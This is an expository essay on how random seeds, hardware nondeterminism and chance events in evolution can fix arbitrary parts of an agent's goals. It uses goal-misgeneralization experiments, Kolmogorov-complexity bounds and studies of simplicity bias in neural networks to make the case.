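# Randomness in training and evolution as a source of arbitrary goal content

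## Goals, description length and the sources of chance

Training a neural network uses random numbers, and evolution depends on chance events such as mutation. This randomness can influence what the resulting agent pursues. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained a hundred agents to reach a yellow line in a small maze. The runs differed only in their random seed, the number from which a computer generates all the pseudo-random choices in a training run. When the agents were then offered a red line and a green line, those with a preference split about evenly.

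### Goals and policies

A policy is the rule by which an agent turns observations into actions or text. In a neural network, the policy comes from the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A goal is what an agent's choices consistently favour, including in situations its training never covered. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, uses a similar informal test, in which an agent has goals if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. A machine that ends up making ice cream in any circumstances therefore has ice cream among its goals. Both definitions concern behaviour, so they don't require the agent to contain an explicit list of aims.

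Two different goals can produce the same behaviour during training and lead to different behaviour only in situations unlike those met in training, which researchers call "out of distribution". An agent can also perform badly in a new setting because it lacks the necessary skill, which reveals little about its goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) calls this capability misgeneralization and distinguishes it from goal misgeneralization, in which the agent competently pursues something its designers did not intend.

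Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give an exact version for reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and training strengthens the ones that earn reward. Let τ be the record of what the agent did in the new setting. One probability, p_agt(τ), says how likely such a record is on average among agents that pursue some reward function or other. Another, p_dev(τ), says how likely it is among mere devices, fixed rules that optimise nothing. If p_agt(τ) exceeds p_dev(τ) on average, the policy counts as goal-directed, and Bayes' rule then ranks the candidate goals R:

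P(R | τ) ∝ P(τ | R) · P(R)

The ranking may not have a clear winner. An agent that always runs to the right might be trying to move right or trying to reach the tall wall at the right-hand end. Langosco and colleagues needed further experiments to favour the simpler reading.

### Description length

The description length of an object x, also called its Kolmogorov complexity and written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x and then stops. A string of a million zeros has a very small description length because a short program can print 0 a million times, and writing the number one million takes about 20 bits.

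The shortest program that outputs a million flips of a fair coin is almost certainly little more than a print command followed by the list of flips. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008) give the counting argument in *Algorithmic Information Theory*. Fewer than 2^m programs are shorter than m bits, so among all strings of n bits, fewer than one in 2^k has a description shorter than n − k bits. For k = 20, this means the chance that a million flips compress by more than 20 bits is below one in a million. Flips of a biased coin can be compressed more. If the coin lands heads 90% of the time, each flip takes about 0.47 bits to describe on average. This is the coin's entropy, the average number of bits needed to say which outcome of a random process occurred.

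K(x) depends on the programming language, but only up to an additive constant, since a program can include a translator from one language to another. Grünwald and Vitányi point out that this makes it fairly meaningless to assign an object one exact value. No program can compute K(x) in general, so in practice people compress the object with a tool like gzip and use the compressed length as an estimate. The definition extends from strings to functions, so it can also apply to policies and goals.

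The conditional description length K(x | y) is the number of additional bits needed to describe x when y is already known. Given a record of the million flips, describing the flips takes almost no additional bits.

### Why the size of a goal matters

The orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom (2012) introduced in *The Superintelligent Will*, brought goals into discussions of description length. It holds that how intelligent an agent is places almost no restriction, in principle, on what it ultimately wants. Bostrom allowed an exception for very unintelligent systems, which might not have enough memory for complex motivations. Armstrong narrows the thesis to goals "of feasible complexity". An agent cannot function as an intelligent being if its goal takes five planets' worth of material to describe, or if it needs twenty years each time it checks what its goal is.

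Those are limits on the goals an agent can hold. The thesis covers which agents could exist, but not which ones a given process will produce. The process also limits how complex a goal can be, because the bits that specify the goal have to come from the training code, the data or chance.

An earlier online draft of *General purpose intelligence* treats chance as a source of new goals. In its example, a few bits are flipped in a working agent, which loses some intelligence, and evolution or some other improvement then restores the intelligence. The restoration will probably undo only part of what the noise did. The draft also asks those who expect all superintelligent machines to converge on a few goals why accidents should narrow the range of results rather than widen it, if the builders can miss the goal they aimed for. This is a good question, but the draft doesn't estimate how much of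 an accident's effect survives further training.

The goals that people would like an AI to have may also require a long description. In *Complexity of value*, Yudkowsky argues that an AI acting well without further human advice would need a great deal of data in its preferences, because the things people care about, such as friendship, knowledge, freedom and novelty, don't reduce to one another. Yudkowsky adds that a very small program might in principle pick out human values by re-running entire evolutionary histories and keeping a species that resembled humanity, but this would take an absurd amount of computing power. A short description can therefore be useless to a programmer. The length of a description also doesn't show where its bits came from, because K(x) counts a bit of human preference the same as a bit from a coin flip.

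### Where chance enters

In the training of a neural network, the main sources of chance are these:

- Initial weights: before training starts, the computer draws the weights at random, often from a bell curve centred on zero.
- Data order: the training program shuffles the examples, usually before each pass through them.
- Dropout: during training, the program sets the outputs of randomly chosen neurons to zero, which discourages the network from fitting its examples too closely.
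- Sampled actions: a reinforcement learning agent draws its actions from a probability distribution, and training then works on whatever those draws happened to bring about.
- Hardware rounding order: graphics chips may add up long lists of numbers in a varying order, and each order rounds slightly differently.

Some methods bring in more. Image classifiers often train on randomly altered copies of their examples, and the maze agents met randomly generated levels.

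Unlike the other sources of chance, rounding order isn't controlled by a seed. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) measured its effect on a single operation at 0.003% of the output, and reported that removing this variation reduces speed by roughly 15%. The small differences grow during training. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) found that the weights of repeated runs on a GPU diverged within 100 steps even with everything else held constant, whereas runs on a CPU could be made to agree completely. The experiments in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) avoided the problem, so fixing the seeds produced the same network every time.

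The sources of chance in training overlap, so five of them don't cause five times the variation of one. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) compared the final loss, the error that training is meant to reduce, across five runs of a language model with 300 million weights under each of several conditions. The standard deviation between runs was 0.0082 when both initial weights and data order varied, 0.0076 when only the initial weights did, and 0.0072 when only the data order did. Five runs per condition is not many, but *The FID Lottery* (2026) reports similar overlap in an image generator, where varying only the initial weights reproduced 67% of the full spread in image quality and varying only the data order reproduced 51%.

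Variation in out-of-distribution behaviour is closer to variation in goals than variation in loss or image quality is. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) found that initial weights and data order affected this behaviour about equally, though neither affected accuracy on data like the training data.

Evolution has its own list:

- Mutation: copying errors, failed repairs and radiation alter DNA, for the most part at random places.
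- Recombination: when an animal makes eggs or sperm, paired chromosomes swap segments and then sort independently, so each offspring receives a different mixture.
- Chance survival: in a finite population some individuals die or find no mate for reasons unrelated to their traits, and the resulting change in how common a trait is goes by the name of drift.
- Developmental noise: genetically identical organisms in identical environments still turn out different.

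Chance is constructive in several of these cases. van Heyningen (2024), in *Stochasticity in genetics and gene regulation*, describes how connections from the eye to the brain first form at random, after which repeated activity reinforces the ones that work. Weinreich, Sgouros and colleagues (2026), in *Wanted*, distinguish noise in inheritance from noise in development. This distinction is useful for thinking about goals because offspring can inherit a mutation, so selection can act on it for many generations, while a random difference in one brain's wiring is mostly lost when that individual dies.

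Rerunning evolution from the same start is the counterpart of changing the seed in training. *Supergenes are not necessary to explain the maintenance of complex alternative phenotypes* reports simulations that did this with identical parameter values, and the runs differed in which mating type survived alongside the "courter/parent" type. Ramanauskas and Şimşek loosely compare the neural network's initial weights to genes and its training levels to an environment. But the initial weights seem closer to developmental noise, since each run draws them afresh and passes nothing on to the next.

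### Random content and systematic content

Many of the unintended goals that agents pursue have little to do with chance. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game, with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end, and this happened across multiple random seeds. Moving right had earned as much reward in training as getting the coin, and was apparently easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues see the same pattern in evolution, which optimises for genetic fitness but produced humans who care more about food and love than about how many descendants they have.

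When every run learns the same shortcut, the cause is in the data or the method, and designers can address it. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the CoinRun agents. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) changes the training method instead. It proves that a substitute goal can persist through training that approximately maximises average reward, but not through training that minimises the agent's largest expected shortfall from the best achievable reward in any environment.

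Some systematic content looks accidental. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the company's models began mentioning goblins and gremlins more often, with use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rising 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward signal meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, which tended to score answers with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets audited. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". The habit also appeared in later models. Its recurrence alone would be weak evidence against chance, since the training data for GPT-5.5 already contained many mentions of goblins, but OpenAI was able to identify the reward signal as a cause and remove it.

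Noise-derived content is the part of a goal that was fixed by chance events during the process and can't be reconstructed from the training method and data. In the notation above, its size is roughly K(goal | method, data). A shortcut that every run learns adds almost nothing to this quantity, because repeating the training would reveal it. A preference that only half the runs learn adds about one bit, to specify whether a given agent has it. A goal can also combine noise-derived content with content that the method and data determine. In the maze, the training data made both red and green usable as cues because the line was yellow, and the seed helped determine which cue a given agent relied on.

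One practical test is therefore to retrain with a new seed, keep everything else the same, and see what changes. The test is less reliable if anything else varies too. Biologists run a version of it with clones. *The emergence and development of behavioral individuality in clonal fish* found that genetically identical Amazon mollies, reared in nearly identical conditions, already behaved differently on their first day of life, and that the identity of the mother did not explain the differences. *Born This Way*, a later study of clonal fish, did find that maternal effects produced differences in behaviour. So some of the variation among clones that looks like noise may have an ordinary cause that the experimenters did not hold fixed.

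### Three questions

Whether chance raises the limit on how complex a goal can be is a mathematical question about how many random bits a process uses and what those bits permit.

Randomness in training or evolution may not affect a system's goals. Two networks trained from different random seeds might each have millions of random bits in their weights and still make the same choices, as could two animals with different neutral mutations.

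Does it matter if randomness in training or evolution gives an agent an arbitrary preference? We have to decide whether the preference is part of the agent's goal or only a flaw in how it pursues another goal. For AI, we also have to ask whether such accidents make a system harder to align, meaning harder to get to pursue what its developers intend.

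## Counting the random bits: what the bound says

Suppose a developer trains an agent on data D, using a method A (the training code and the network's design) and a string r of random bits, and the agent ends up with a goal G. Anyone who has A, D, r and a large enough computer can repeat the training and reproduce the agent and its goal. Instructions for repeating the training are therefore one way to describe G, and their length is an upper limit on K(G).

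### Deriving the bound

The derivation takes three steps:

1. Take the shortest program that outputs A, the shortest that outputs D and the shortest that outputs r. Their lengths are K(A), K(D) and K(r).
2. Join the three programs end to end. The computer has to know where one stops and the next begins, so Grünwald and Vitányi define description length with self-delimiting programs. No valid program is the opening stretch of another, so the joined string splits in only one way.
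3. Put a short fixed program in front. It runs the three programs, trains the agent by applying A to D and r, and works out what the agent's choices consistently favour. Call its length c.

The whole string outputs G, so

K(G) ≤ K(A) + K(D) + K(r) + c

The constant c includes the rule that infers a goal from an agent's behaviour. Nobody has written such a rule in full, but the same rule would work for every agent, so c doesn't grow with the size of the training run. In reinforcement learning, the simulated environment counts as part of A.

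The bound is only an upper limit, because different random strings can lead to the same goal.

For someone who already has A and D, only r is missing. This gives the conditional form:

K(G | A, D) ≤ K(r) + c

If r comes from a seed of k bits, there are only 2^k possible seeds, so with A and D fixed, training can end in at most 2^k different goals. Each of those goals may still be very long to write out. Grünwald and Vitányi note that a source with only two possible messages conveys at most one bit, even though each message can have an arbitrarily high description length. In the same way, a coin flip could choose between two goals that each take a gigabyte to describe. The flip would supply one bit of the chosen goal, and the method and data would supply the rest.

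### The average over many runs

If r is truly random, the goal is itself the outcome of a random process. Let P be its probability distribution, so that P(G) is the share of random strings that lead to the goal G. Grünwald and Vitányi give a theorem that limits the average description length on both sides:

H(P) ≤ average of K(G) ≤ H(P) + K(P) + c

H(P) is the entropy of the distribution, and K(P) is the length of the shortest program that computes its probabilities. The left half holds because no unambiguous code can have an average length below the entropy. The right half holds because we can specify a goal by describing the distribution once and then using a code that gives more likely goals shorter codewords. A goal with probability p gets a codeword of about log₂(1/p) bits.

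A program that has A and D can compute P by running the training on every possible r and counting the results. Given A and D, the K(P) term therefore shrinks to a constant, and the average of K(G | A, D) equals H(P) up to a constant. This means the average amount of noise-derived content in a goal is the entropy of the goals that repeated runs produce, so retraining with new seeds can measure it.

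An even split between two goals has an entropy of one bit, and a three-to-one split has 0.81 bits. The constant in the theorem could be larger than either, so entropy is the more meaningful number for quantities this small. Because entropy is an average, it can hide rare cases. If 999 runs in 1,000 produce one goal and the remaining run produces another, the entropy is about 0.011 bits, but specifying the rare outcome takes about 10 bits.

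### How much the data already allow

For a modern language model, K(D) is so large that we can learn almost nothing about the goal from the sum of the three terms. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 1.61 billion weights that the company Gensyn trained on 400 billion tokens (word fragments). Near the end of training, its average training loss was 2.60 nats, or 3.75 bits, per token.

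Loss also measures compression, since a model that predicts the next token well can encode it in few bits. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a code in which the sender and receiver train identical models in step. The sender encodes each token before the models learn from it, and never has to transmit the weights. At 3.75 bits per token, the training data of OPEN-1B come to about 1.5 trillion bits, or 190 gigabytes. This is a rough upper estimate of K(D), and a better model would lower it somewhat.

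The finished model has far fewer bits than that. Its weights take 16 bits each, or about 26 billion in total. The weights and the network's design describe the model completely, so K(G) can't be much above 26 billion bits. The term for the data alone is nearly sixty times as large, so adding K(r) to it makes no practical difference.

The sum is informative for some systems. AlphaZero, a program that plays board games, learned from the rules and from games against itself, without any human games. Finzi and colleagues point out that both the rules and the learning algorithm are simple to describe. K(A) + K(D) is therefore small for such a system, and if its random moves came from a truly random source, K(r) could be the largest term in the bound.

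For a model trained on human text, the useful quantity is K(G | A, D), the noise-derived content.

### Broken symmetry

*Chaitin-Kolmogorov Complexity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (Pearlmutter and Rosenfeld, 1990) applied this kind of accounting to neural networks. It first compared them with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which stores its training examples and labels a new input by looking at the closest ones. Anyone with the same program and examples can build an identical classifier, so the classifier's description length can't exceed that of the program and data together. A trained neural network can have a longer description because its training also uses random bits.

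Those bits are used to break symmetry. If all the neurons in a layer started with equal weights, training would change them all equally and they would never compute different things, so programmers start with small random weights. The smallest example in the paper is a single-unit network learning "exclusive or", a function that is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. One unit can't represent this function. With all its weights at zero, it outputs 1/2 in each of the four possible cases. Pearlmutter and Rosenfeld describe this as a balance point from which the unit can improve by placing its dividing line to get one case right. The data don't favour any particular placement, so the placement is random.

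In a larger network, chance can determine which of the awkward training examples the network fails to fit. When many functions fit the examples equally well, chance can also determine how the network treats inputs outside the training set. The maze agents' choice between red and green is an example of this.

The number of bits can be large. Pearlmutter and Rosenfeld imagine a learner that computes the parity of a 32-bit input (whether the number of ones is odd), but with 10,000 exceptions that depend on chance. The parity rule takes a few words to state, but specifying the exceptions among 4.3 billion possible inputs takes about 200,000 bits.

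Their bound concerns f, the function that the trained network computes. In the notation used here, and leaving out a constant, it is

average of K(f) ≤ K(D) + K(A) + H(f | D)

The last term is the entropy of the functions that training on D might produce. It must enter as a positive amount, despite the confusing minus sign in the paper's notation. The entropy can't exceed the information in the random starting weights. Pearlmutter and Rosenfeld argue that several standard techniques improve results on new data because they reduce this entropy. Weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, leaves the network less freedom to break symmetries arbitrarily. Early stopping ends training before too many symmetries have broken.

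They then propose training many copies of a network with different random starts and averaging their outputs. With infinitely many copies, the average contains no random content, because it depends only on the probabilities of the different outcomes, which anyone with A and D could in principle work out. Its description length is therefore at most K(A) + K(D) plus a few bits for the instruction to replicate and average.

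This argument doesn't carry over exactly to a finite number of copies. An exact description of an average of 17 networks may need the random starting weights of all 17, which is more random content than one network has. But the average is closer to the infinite one than a single network is, so the random details have less influence on its output.

The experiment in the paper used 17 networks, after a disk failure destroyed three of the original 20. Each had two inputs, 20 hidden units and one output, and they differed only in their initial weights. The task was to tell which side of a straight line a point had come from. Pearlmutter and Rosenfeld flipped 10% of the labels at random and then shifted each point slightly, so even a perfect classifier would make mistakes. They trained the networks on 200 points and tested them on 1,000.

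| Classifier | Errors on 200 training points | Errors on 1,000 test points |
|---|---|---|
| Single network, mean of 17 | 6.1 | 223 |
| Average of the 17 networks | 4 | 200 |
| Network without hidden units | 31 | 169 |
| Perfect classifier | not given | 170 |

The average of the 17 networks made fewer errors on the test points than any single network, the best of which made 205. This supports the claim that random starts were adding something harmful, but only indirectly supports the theory, because the experiment measured errors rather than description lengths.

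The network without hidden units did better still. Its boundary can only be a straight line, which happened to be the right shape, and it made about as few test errors as any classifier could. It also made 31 errors in training, because it couldn't fit the mislabelled points. The larger networks fitted most of those points, which hurt their test results. On average they made 54 more test errors than the simple network, and averaging removed 23 of them. Some of the remaining 31 extra test errors may be random content that 17 copies were too few to cancel, but much of the rest probably came from the mislabelled points, which were the same for all the networks. Averaging can't remove a fault that every copy shares, but a better choice of A removed nearly all of the excess errors.

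Averaging would also be an odd way to repair a goal. An average of the maze agents would go to the red line and the green line about half the time each. This would remove the arbitrary preference, but it would not produce the goal the designers intended, if they intended one for those colours.

### A ledger for a training run

The random bits in a training run are easy to count if we treat each draw as a true coin flip. The sizes below are made up but realistic in order of magnitude.

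| Source of chance | Assumed size | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 7 billion weights of 16 bits | 112 billion (14 GB) |
| Dropout | 1,000 neurons, each off 10% of the time, for 1 million examples | 470 million |
| Data order | one shuffle of 1 million examples | 18.5 million |
| Sampled actions | 1 million choices among 4 equally likely actions | 2 million |
| One seed that generates all of these | 64 bits | 64 |

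The figure for data order is the base-2 logarithm of the number of ways to arrange a million examples. That number is 1,000,000 × 999,999 × … × 1, and its logarithm is about 18.5 million. The figure for the initial weights is the storage they take up, at 16 bits per weight. Their entropy is lower, because a bell curve makes some 16-bit patterns much more common than others. In OPEN-1B's number format, it is closer to 10 bits per weight than to 16.

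In practice, a program usually generates all these draws from a seed. According to the documentation for PyTorch, a widely used training library, *torch.manual_seed* maps every permitted input to a 64-bit seed. The generator is part of the training code, so K(A) already covers it. If one seed controls everything, the hundred billion random-looking bits in the ledger add at most about 64 bits to the description of the goal. Three separate seeds add at most 192.

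Donaghy and colleagues trained OPEN-1B without dropout and derived all the randomness from a single seed, 42, which fixed the initial weights, the mixture of sources and the order of the documents. An unrestricted shuffle of the 332 million documents would take about 8.9 billion bits to write down, but the number 42 takes about 11 bits in the standard self-delimiting code that Grünwald and Vitányi give. The method and the data therefore leave unexplained at most 11 bits, plus the constant, of whatever OPEN-1B favours.

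The seed may still have had a large effect, because the bound limits only how many bits chance contributes, and a few bits can make the difference between goals that lead to very different behaviour. It doesn't matter that 42 is a conventional choice rather than a random draw, since the number has no connection with anything the model might come to favour.

### Pseudo-random numbers and computing time

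A pseudo-random generator stretches a short seed into a long string that looks random. Finzi and colleagues use the strict definition from cryptography, which requires that no polynomial-time algorithm can tell the generator's output from true coin flips with more than a negligible advantage. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Nobody has proved that generators meeting this definition exist. Their existence depends on the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography also assumes that one-way functions exist.

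JAX, another training library, generates random numbers by encrypting the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, with the seed as the key. OPEN-1B also computes each random number directly from the seed and a position in the sequence. Its generator, Philox, is built for speed, not secrecy, so the strict guarantee may not hold for it.

Where the guarantee holds, retraining agents from many seeds should produce a range of goals that closely matches what true randomness would give, at least for goals that are practical to test for. Finzi and colleagues illustrate the reasoning with a sorting algorithm. If the algorithm ran noticeably slower on pseudo-random numbers than on true random ones, its running time would be a test that distinguishes the two, and the definition of pseudo-randomness rules out such tests. Similarly, if agents trained from seeds developed some goal noticeably more often than agents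 trained from coin flips, and a fast test could detect that goal, then training followed by the test would also distinguish the two.

K(x) sets no limit on how long a program may run, but adding a time limit would not make the hundred billion bits count again. Although recovering a seed from its output is slow, the shortest program can contain the seed and run the generator, which is fast. As Finzi and colleagues note, the time-limited description length of the output is still at most k + c for a seed of k bits.

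Time-bounded entropy does become large. It is the average number of bits needed to encode the output with the best model that runs within the time limit and has no access to the seed. For a generator that stretches k bits to n, Finzi and colleagues prove that the time-bounded entropy lies between n − 2 − nε and n + c, where ε is the negligible advantage in the definition. So a developer who has kept the seed can encode the initial weights in 64 bits, but one who has lost it needs tens of billions. The output also has almost no "epiplexity", their name for the structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract.

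Unlike the generator's output, a goal follows from the seed only through the whole training run, which for OPEN-1B took 27.8 days on 48 graphics chips. A program limited to one day on the same machines could not repeat the training to find the goal, so it would have to contain the weights or some shorter summary of what the model favours. With a tight time limit, K(G | A, D) could therefore be far above 64 bits. This time-limited value may be the more relevant one for a developer who wants to know what a model will do next week.

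### Noise from the hardware

A random seed does not control the order in which a graphics chip adds numbers. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) trained models on three types of Nvidia chip with the same seed and the same data order, and the final weights differed. They then removed the difference by having one machine log whether it rounded certain intermediate results up, down or not at all, and having the other machine copy that rounding. Different chips then produced exactly the same weights for an image classifier with 23 million weights and for GPT-2, a language model with 117 million.

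The log shows how hardware noise enters the ledger. Each entry is a choice among three options, so it takes at most 1.6 bits, and the bound becomes

K(G | A, D) ≤ K(seed) + K(log) + c

A long training run has many entries, so the bound rises from 64 bits to the length of a large file.

Some of what the log records is not random. Donaghy and colleagues distinguish determinism (getting the same result each time on the same machine) from reproducibility (getting it on any machine). If a chip runs in a deterministic mode, its rounding follows from its design, so the chip's name and the software version replace the whole log. Chance remains where the order of additions depends on the timing of thousands of parallel operations, which varies from run to run.

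How far such differences grow depends on when they occur. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) removed every other source of noise, trained a network up to a chosen step, copied it and slightly changed the copy's weights, then trained both in exactly the same way. Early in training, changing a single weight was enough to make the two networks reliably end up at different solutions. This sensitivity fell quickly as training went on, and pre-trained networks were orders of magnitude more stable. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites earlier work in which changing even a single bit in the initial weights led to vastly different final models. These experiments compared weights and internal workings, not goals, but they suggest that if hardware noise affects goals, most of the effect comes from the start of training.

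Developers can remove hardware noise if they accept slower training. For OPEN-1B, Donaghy and colleagues fixed the order of every addition and wrote their own random number generator, because ordinary processors, Nvidia chips and Apple chips produce three different sequences from the same seed. Anyone can repeat any step of the training on a single machine and get exactly the published result, so the figure of 11 bits for the seed accounts for all the randomness in the training. The training ran about five times slower than an optimised version would have.

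### Can chance supply human values?

Random bits can make a goal more complex, but they almost never make it more informative about something that had no influence on them. Leonid Levin proved this in the 1970s and 1980s. The results use mutual information, which is defined for two strings x and y as

I(x : y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x, y)

Here K(x, y) is the length of the shortest program that outputs both strings. Mutual information is therefore the number of bits saved by describing them together. Two copies of a book share nearly all their information, while two separate series of coin flips share almost none.

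Levin, in *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories*, shows that no computation on x alone can increase its information about y by more than a constant. "Torturing an uninformed witness cannot give information about the crime!" is the paper's summary. Adding random bits z hardly helps. Vereshchagin (2019), in *Proofs of conservation inequalities for Levin’s notion of mutual information of 1974*, states this part as an inequality:

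average over z of 2^I(x, z : y) ≤ 2^(I(x : y) + c)

The probability form follows because a positive quantity is at least t times its average with probability at most 1/t. With t = 2^(d − c), the probability that the random bits raise the information about y by d bits or more is at most 2^(c − d). *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* and *Algorithmic Statistics* both state this result as a chance of the order of 2^(−d) for a d-bit increase.

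To apply it to training, let V be a string that describes human values. Let x be the method and the data together, and let z be the random string r. Training computes the goal from x and z, so

probability that I(G : V) ≥ I(A, D : V) + d is at most 2^(c − d)

Leaving the constant aside, random bits add 20 bits of information about human values in about one run in a million, and 100 bits in fewer than one run in 10^30. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026), a paper on learning theory, has a similar theorem called "No information ex nihilo", which covers learning algorithms with and without randomness.

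So if human values take a long description, and the method and data contain little of it, no developer can expect a lucky seed to supply the rest. But the inequality doesn't rule out most of the ways that chance could matter.

The bound doesn't limit complexity. Levin (2013), in *Forbidden Information*, notes that strings of any complexity are easy to generate with a set of dice. Chance can therefore fill a goal with arbitrary detail, as long as the detail isn't about V. The bound also doesn't prevent losses, so a random event in training could leave the agent with less information about human values than the data offered.

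The theorem also doesn't limit what the data can supply. Levin goes on to postulate that no physical process can produce much information about a sequence defined purely by mathematics. On this view, all the mathematics ever published contains little information about the full list of true statements in arithmetic. Human values are facts about people rather than a sequence of this kind, and people's writing contains a great deal of evidence about them. A model trained on 1.5 trillion bits of human text and code has plenty of this evidence to draw on, though the theorem doesn't guarantee that the model's goal will reflect it.

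A developer can also train with many seeds, have people judge the resulting agents and keep the best one. Choosing one agent out of 1,024 can add about 10 bits of information about human values. Those bits come from the judges, so they count as data rather than luck.

An agent needs information about human values to pursue them reliably, but high mutual information between its goal and V doesn't guarantee that the goal agrees with those values. An agent that worked to defeat everything people value would need a nearly complete description of those values, so its goal would share almost all the information in V.

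Finally, the probability form of the bound allows small gains by chance. If training is equally likely to produce either of two goals and people prefer one of them, half of all runs will produce the preferred goal, a gain of one bit. With ten independent choices of this kind, all ten will come out as people prefer in about one run in a thousand.

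## Why most random bits never reach behaviour

A network's initial weights contain far more random bits than its behaviour can express. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, studied a network small enough to count both. It has seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one binary output. Its 2,001 weights contain about 64,000 bits, at 32 bits per weight. But seven binary inputs can form only 2^7 = 128 patterns, so 128 one-bit answers describe everything the network does.

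The "parameter-function map", as Valle Pérez and colleagues call it, takes a setting of the weights to the function the network computes. Many settings give the same function, partly because of a simple symmetry. If two hidden units in the same layer are swapped, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, the next layer adds the same numbers in a different order, so the output stays the same apart from rounding. A layer of forty units has about 2^159 possible orders, and the network has two such layers, so a typical setting has about 2^318 rearrangements that compute the same function. About 318 of the random bits therefore determine only the order of the units within their layers.

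Counting shows that the symmetry is a small part of the redundancy. Treat the 64,000 bits as independent coin flips. The weights determine the function, so

H(weights) = H(function) + H(weights | function)

The function's entropy is at most 128 bits, so the last term is at least 63,900 bits, and no input can reveal any of them.

A language model has so many possible inputs that counting the functions it could compute gives no useful limit on how much of its randomness reaches behaviour. That amount depends on how unevenly the weight settings are divided among those functions.

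### A limit on complicated outputs

Simplicity bias is the tendency of a process to produce outputs with short descriptions far more often than outputs with long ones. Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, derived a limit on the probability P(x) that a random input to a map f produces the output x:

1. Write a program that runs f on every possible input and lists each output with its probability. The program needs only f and the size n of the input space.
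2. Give each output a codeword of about log₂(1/P(x)) bits. The program and the codeword together describe x, so K(x | f, n) ≤ log₂(1/P(x)) + c.
3. Rearrange this to get P(x) ≤ 2^(−K(x | f, n) + c).
4. If f is itself simple, knowing it hardly shortens the description of x, so K(x) can replace K(x | f, n).

In practice, Dingle and colleagues replace K(x) with an estimate K̃(x) from a compression algorithm. Their working formula is

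P(x) ≲ 2^(−a·K̃(x) − b)

where a and b are constants that depend on the map. If a is 1, each additional bit of description halves the limit.

This argument implies only that any bias in a simple map must favour simple outputs. As Valle Pérez and colleagues point out, it doesn't prove that any given map is biased. Dingle and colleagues found such a bias in several systems. For RNA molecules 55 letters long, half of all sequences fold into fewer than 0.1% of the possible shapes, and the common shapes are simple. *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity* lists later examples, including protein structures and deep neural networks.

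They also built a map with a strong bias unrelated to simplicity. It multiplies a 32-bit input by a 32 × 32 table of random plus and minus ones, then turns each result into a 0 or 1. The table contains 1,024 random bits, many more than the output has, so the particular table determines which outputs are common.

Training is also a map, from random bits to goals, and it isn't a simple map because it includes all the training data. The fourth step therefore fails, but the third still holds:

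P(G) ≤ 2^(−K(G | A, D) + c)

Ignoring the constant, a goal that needs 100 bits beyond the method and data will appear in at most one run in 2^100. Any particular goal with a lot of noise-derived content is therefore very unlikely. But there may be so many such goals that training usually produces one of them, and only experiments can show whether it does.

### Networks with seven inputs

Valle Pérez and colleagues drew random weights for their small network up to 10 billion times and, without training it, recorded which function it computed each time. There are 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) possible functions. If all were equally likely, 10 billion draws would almost certainly never produce the same function twice.

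Some functions came up many times. The frequencies closely followed Zipf's law, under which the r-th most common function has a probability of about 1/(89r). All the common functions were easy to compress. Drawing the weights from a different distribution made little difference.

If Zipf's law holds for the whole ranking, probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude, and the entropy of the function is about 70 bits instead of 128. But 10 billion draws are only enough to test the law at the top of the ranking.

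In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), Mingard, Rees and colleagues then tested how the bias affects training. They showed networks the correct answers for 64 of the 128 inputs, which leaves 2^64 functions that fit those answers. A learner that picks one of these functions at random does no better than chance on the other 64 inputs. Trained networks did much better when the target function was simple.

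To test whether simplicity bias was the cause, Mingard and colleagues weakened it in ten-layer networks by drawing the initial weights from a wider bell curve. They trained networks from 1,000 random starts for each width of curve. Networks initialized from the narrow curve most often settled on a function simpler than the target. Those initialized from a curve eight times as wide tended to settle on functions more complex than the target, and they made many more errors on simple targets.

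Even the weakened bias made the simplest functions about 10^25 times as likely as the average function. This was still too weak because the number of functions with description length K grows as 2^K. A probability that falls as 2^(−K) cancels this growth, so a random network is about equally likely to have any level of complexity. If the probability falls more slowly, complex functions are more likely overall because there are so many more of them. Mingard and colleagues describe the cancellation as exact in the published version, *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025).

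The experiment also suggests that designers influence how much chance affects behaviour. Mingard and colleagues prove in the supplement that the bias disappears in the limit of infinitely many layers with widely spread initial weights. All functions are then equally likely, so each of the 128 answers is effectively a coin flip. People rarely train networks with settings like these, partly because such networks work badly.

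### A million retrained digit classifiers

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues made the most direct measurement in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020). SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error on a small random batch of examples. The researchers trained a network a million times to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. Each run used the same 10,000 training images and continued until the network classified all of them correctly. They then recorded its answers on 100 new images.

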